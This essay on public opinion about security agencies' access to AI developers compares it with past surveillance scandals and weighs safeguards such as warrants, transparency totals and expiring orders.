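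YouGov's results also matched a pattern from the years after Snowden. In 2014–15 the Pew Research Center found that 82% of Americans accepted monitoring of suspected terrorists' communications, while 57% found monitoring of US citizens unacceptable. YouGov's figures were 75% and 60%. The surveys were worded differently, so the small differences probably mean little, but the gap in acceptance between monitoring suspects and monitoring everyone else has lasted more than a decade.

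Canadians were more willing to see companies report their users. In March, the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reported the views of 4,005 adults on chatbot users who discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics". Of these adults, 45% wanted companies to be legally required to report such users only if the activity was illegal, and another 32% wanted this even if it was only potentially illegal. The survey took place a month after the shooting and reminded people of it, so support may since have fallen. The question also covered all crimes, including minor ones. In a survey of subscribers to The Logic (2026), a Canadian business publication, 77% supported mandatory reporting of suspected imminent violence, but nearly all had reservations about trusting chatbot companies with their privacy.

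### Whom a scandal discredits

Public support for giving a security agency access to AI developers depends on whether people think the developers need someone to check them and whether they trust the agency to use its access only for the stated purpose. A scandal at a company should mainly affect the first judgement, and a scandal at an agency should mainly affect the second.

The earlier scandals fit this. Support for regulating internet platforms rose by 14 points after Cambridge Analytica, and disapproval of the NSA's data collection rose by six points after Snowden's leaks. The two changes are only loosely comparable, since people were answering different questions.

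OpenAI lost credibility after Tumbler Ridge because it had told the police too little, and most Canadians then wanted AI companies to have a duty to tell them more. In the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI lost some users for helping a security agency. The two complaints came within a month of each other, but the first concerned a user whom OpenAI's own staff had flagged for violent chats, while the second concerned surveillance of people nobody suspected of anything.

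If customers punish developers for working with the Pentagon, the agency suffers too, because developers then have a reason to refuse or to cooperate secretly. Secret cooperation is risky. When PRISM was exposed in 2013, the companies involved lost credibility for complying with orders they could not discuss.

YouGov's survey suggests that distrust also depends on the agency. Among Democrats, 45% said technology companies should never share customers' data with the immigration agency ICE, but only 16% said the same about the FBI. Among Republicans, 9% said "never" for each agency. Democrats' answers about ICE probably reflect their opposition to its immigration enforcement as well as any concern about privacy.

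This also shows the main weakness of the argument, which assumes that the public agrees on who has been discredited. In 2026 the parties often did not. Most Democrats saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a reason to distrust the Pentagon, while most Republicans sided with the Pentagon. The parties switched places on NSA surveillance when the presidency changed hands, and they could switch again on AI. An agency that relies on one party's support could lose much of it at the next election.

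People who lose trust in a company don't necessarily trust security agencies more. When Morning Consult asked whom people most trusted on AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, while 14% chose the military and 14% chose AI companies. Someone who loses trust in an AI developer may want outside oversight, but not from the military.

### Is agency access worth the risk?

The best argument for agency access is that security agencies know things other testers don't. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, a tester needs to know what attackers can already do, and some of that is secret. Agencies can also act faster than lawmakers, who may take years to respond to a new danger. The Commerce Department stopped access to Fable 5 three days after its release.

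The surveillance cases partly support the claim about expertise. PCLOB found Section 702 useful against terrorism and the bulk phone records programme nearly useless, but outsiders could not tell which was useful until the leaks led to a review.

The June restriction weakens the argument that security agencies would bring expertise and speed to AI oversight. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, although the US government had helped test the safeguards before release. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if the company is right, the shutdown prevented very little. The shutdown also took a security tool away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that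 blunt restrictions can slow the repair of software flaws.

Acting first could still be reasonable when officials don't yet know how serious a flaw is. A few weeks without a new model does much less harm than an attack on a hospital or a bank. The problem in June was that the government's letter gave the company no specifics to answer, and the order covered every foreigner in the world.

The objections to agency access are secrecy, change of purpose and retaliation, and secrecy makes the other two hard to detect. The clearest example of a change of purpose is the phone records programme, which relied on a law written for ordinary investigations. An agency that learns through testing how to make an AI model attack computers could use that knowledge for its own attacks. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the tests are classified.

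Government retaliation is a more immediate risk for an AI developer than for its users. A developer that needs the government's permission to release its models may hesitate to criticise the government or refuse a contract. One court has already found that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic, although another court upheld a parallel measure.

### Which safeguards have worked?

A civilian body such as CAISI can stand between developers and security agencies, but that alone guarantees little. In the phone records programme, Section 215 gave the FBI the power to request records, but the records went straight to the NSA. CAISI is a more substantial buffer because it does its own technical work, and its favourable assessment of Fable 5's safeguards may have helped end the June restriction. But it answers to the Commerce Secretary, whose department had imposed the restriction, so it could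 not have acted as an independent referee.

In YouGov's survey, 35% thought companies should always or usually share customers' data with the FBI on request, compared with 25% for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency. So the public doesn't simply prefer civilian agencies. People may ask whether an agency has a good reason to want the data before they ask what kind of agency it is.

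Keeping model testing separate from user data would address the most widespread objection, since testers need the model but not anyone's conversations. In practice, the separation is less clean. VKTR reports that Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks that unfold over many requests. The company says it will not use the data for training or for anything unrelated to safety, but an investigator with a warrant can also obtain conversations stored for safety. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity to the government is another way for user data to reach agencies, and its value as a safeguard depends on how narrowly the company defines "malicious".

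Publishing numbers takes little effort and has worked before. The figures on Section 702 let Americans see its growth. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, opposes simply lowering the threshold for reports and wants companies to disclose their standards for referring users to the police, along with yearly totals of what they hand over. The public could spot a sudden increase from the totals, but couldn't judge whether each disclosure was justified. Telling the affected users would help with that, and 79% of Americans told YouGov that platforms should have to notify users when government agencies request their data. Investigators would need to be able to delay some notices, because a suspect could otherwise destroy evidence.

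Warrants have the strongest public support of these safeguards. Morning Consult found that 70% of Americans thought using AI to monitor people without a warrant violated the Constitution. About half the public sided with the FBI against Apple in 2016, when the FBI had a court order for one dead attacker's phone. Briefly's *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance* summarises the case for requiring warrants for chat logs, which can reveal more than a person would tell anyone else. But a warrant requirement would not cover data that agencies buy from brokers or reports that companies volunteer, and it would do little for most of ChatGPT's users, who live outside the United States.

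Expiry dates have the best record of forcing a decision, as with the end of the phone records programme and the lapse of Section 702. But surveillance can continue for a time after a lapse, as it did under Section 702. In the Data for Progress survey, only 12% of voters wanted Congress to renew the surveillance law unchanged, while 37% wanted new limits on buying personal data and 37% wanted no renewal.

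The same approach could apply to a single order. A law could let officials block a model immediately, but the block would expire after, say, two weeks unless they persuaded a judge to extend it. Classified evidence could stay secret from the public, as it does in the surveillance court, if the developer had a lawyer with security clearance who could see it and respond. Agencies could still act as quickly as they want, and a company such as Anthropic would get the fair hearing it asked for in June.
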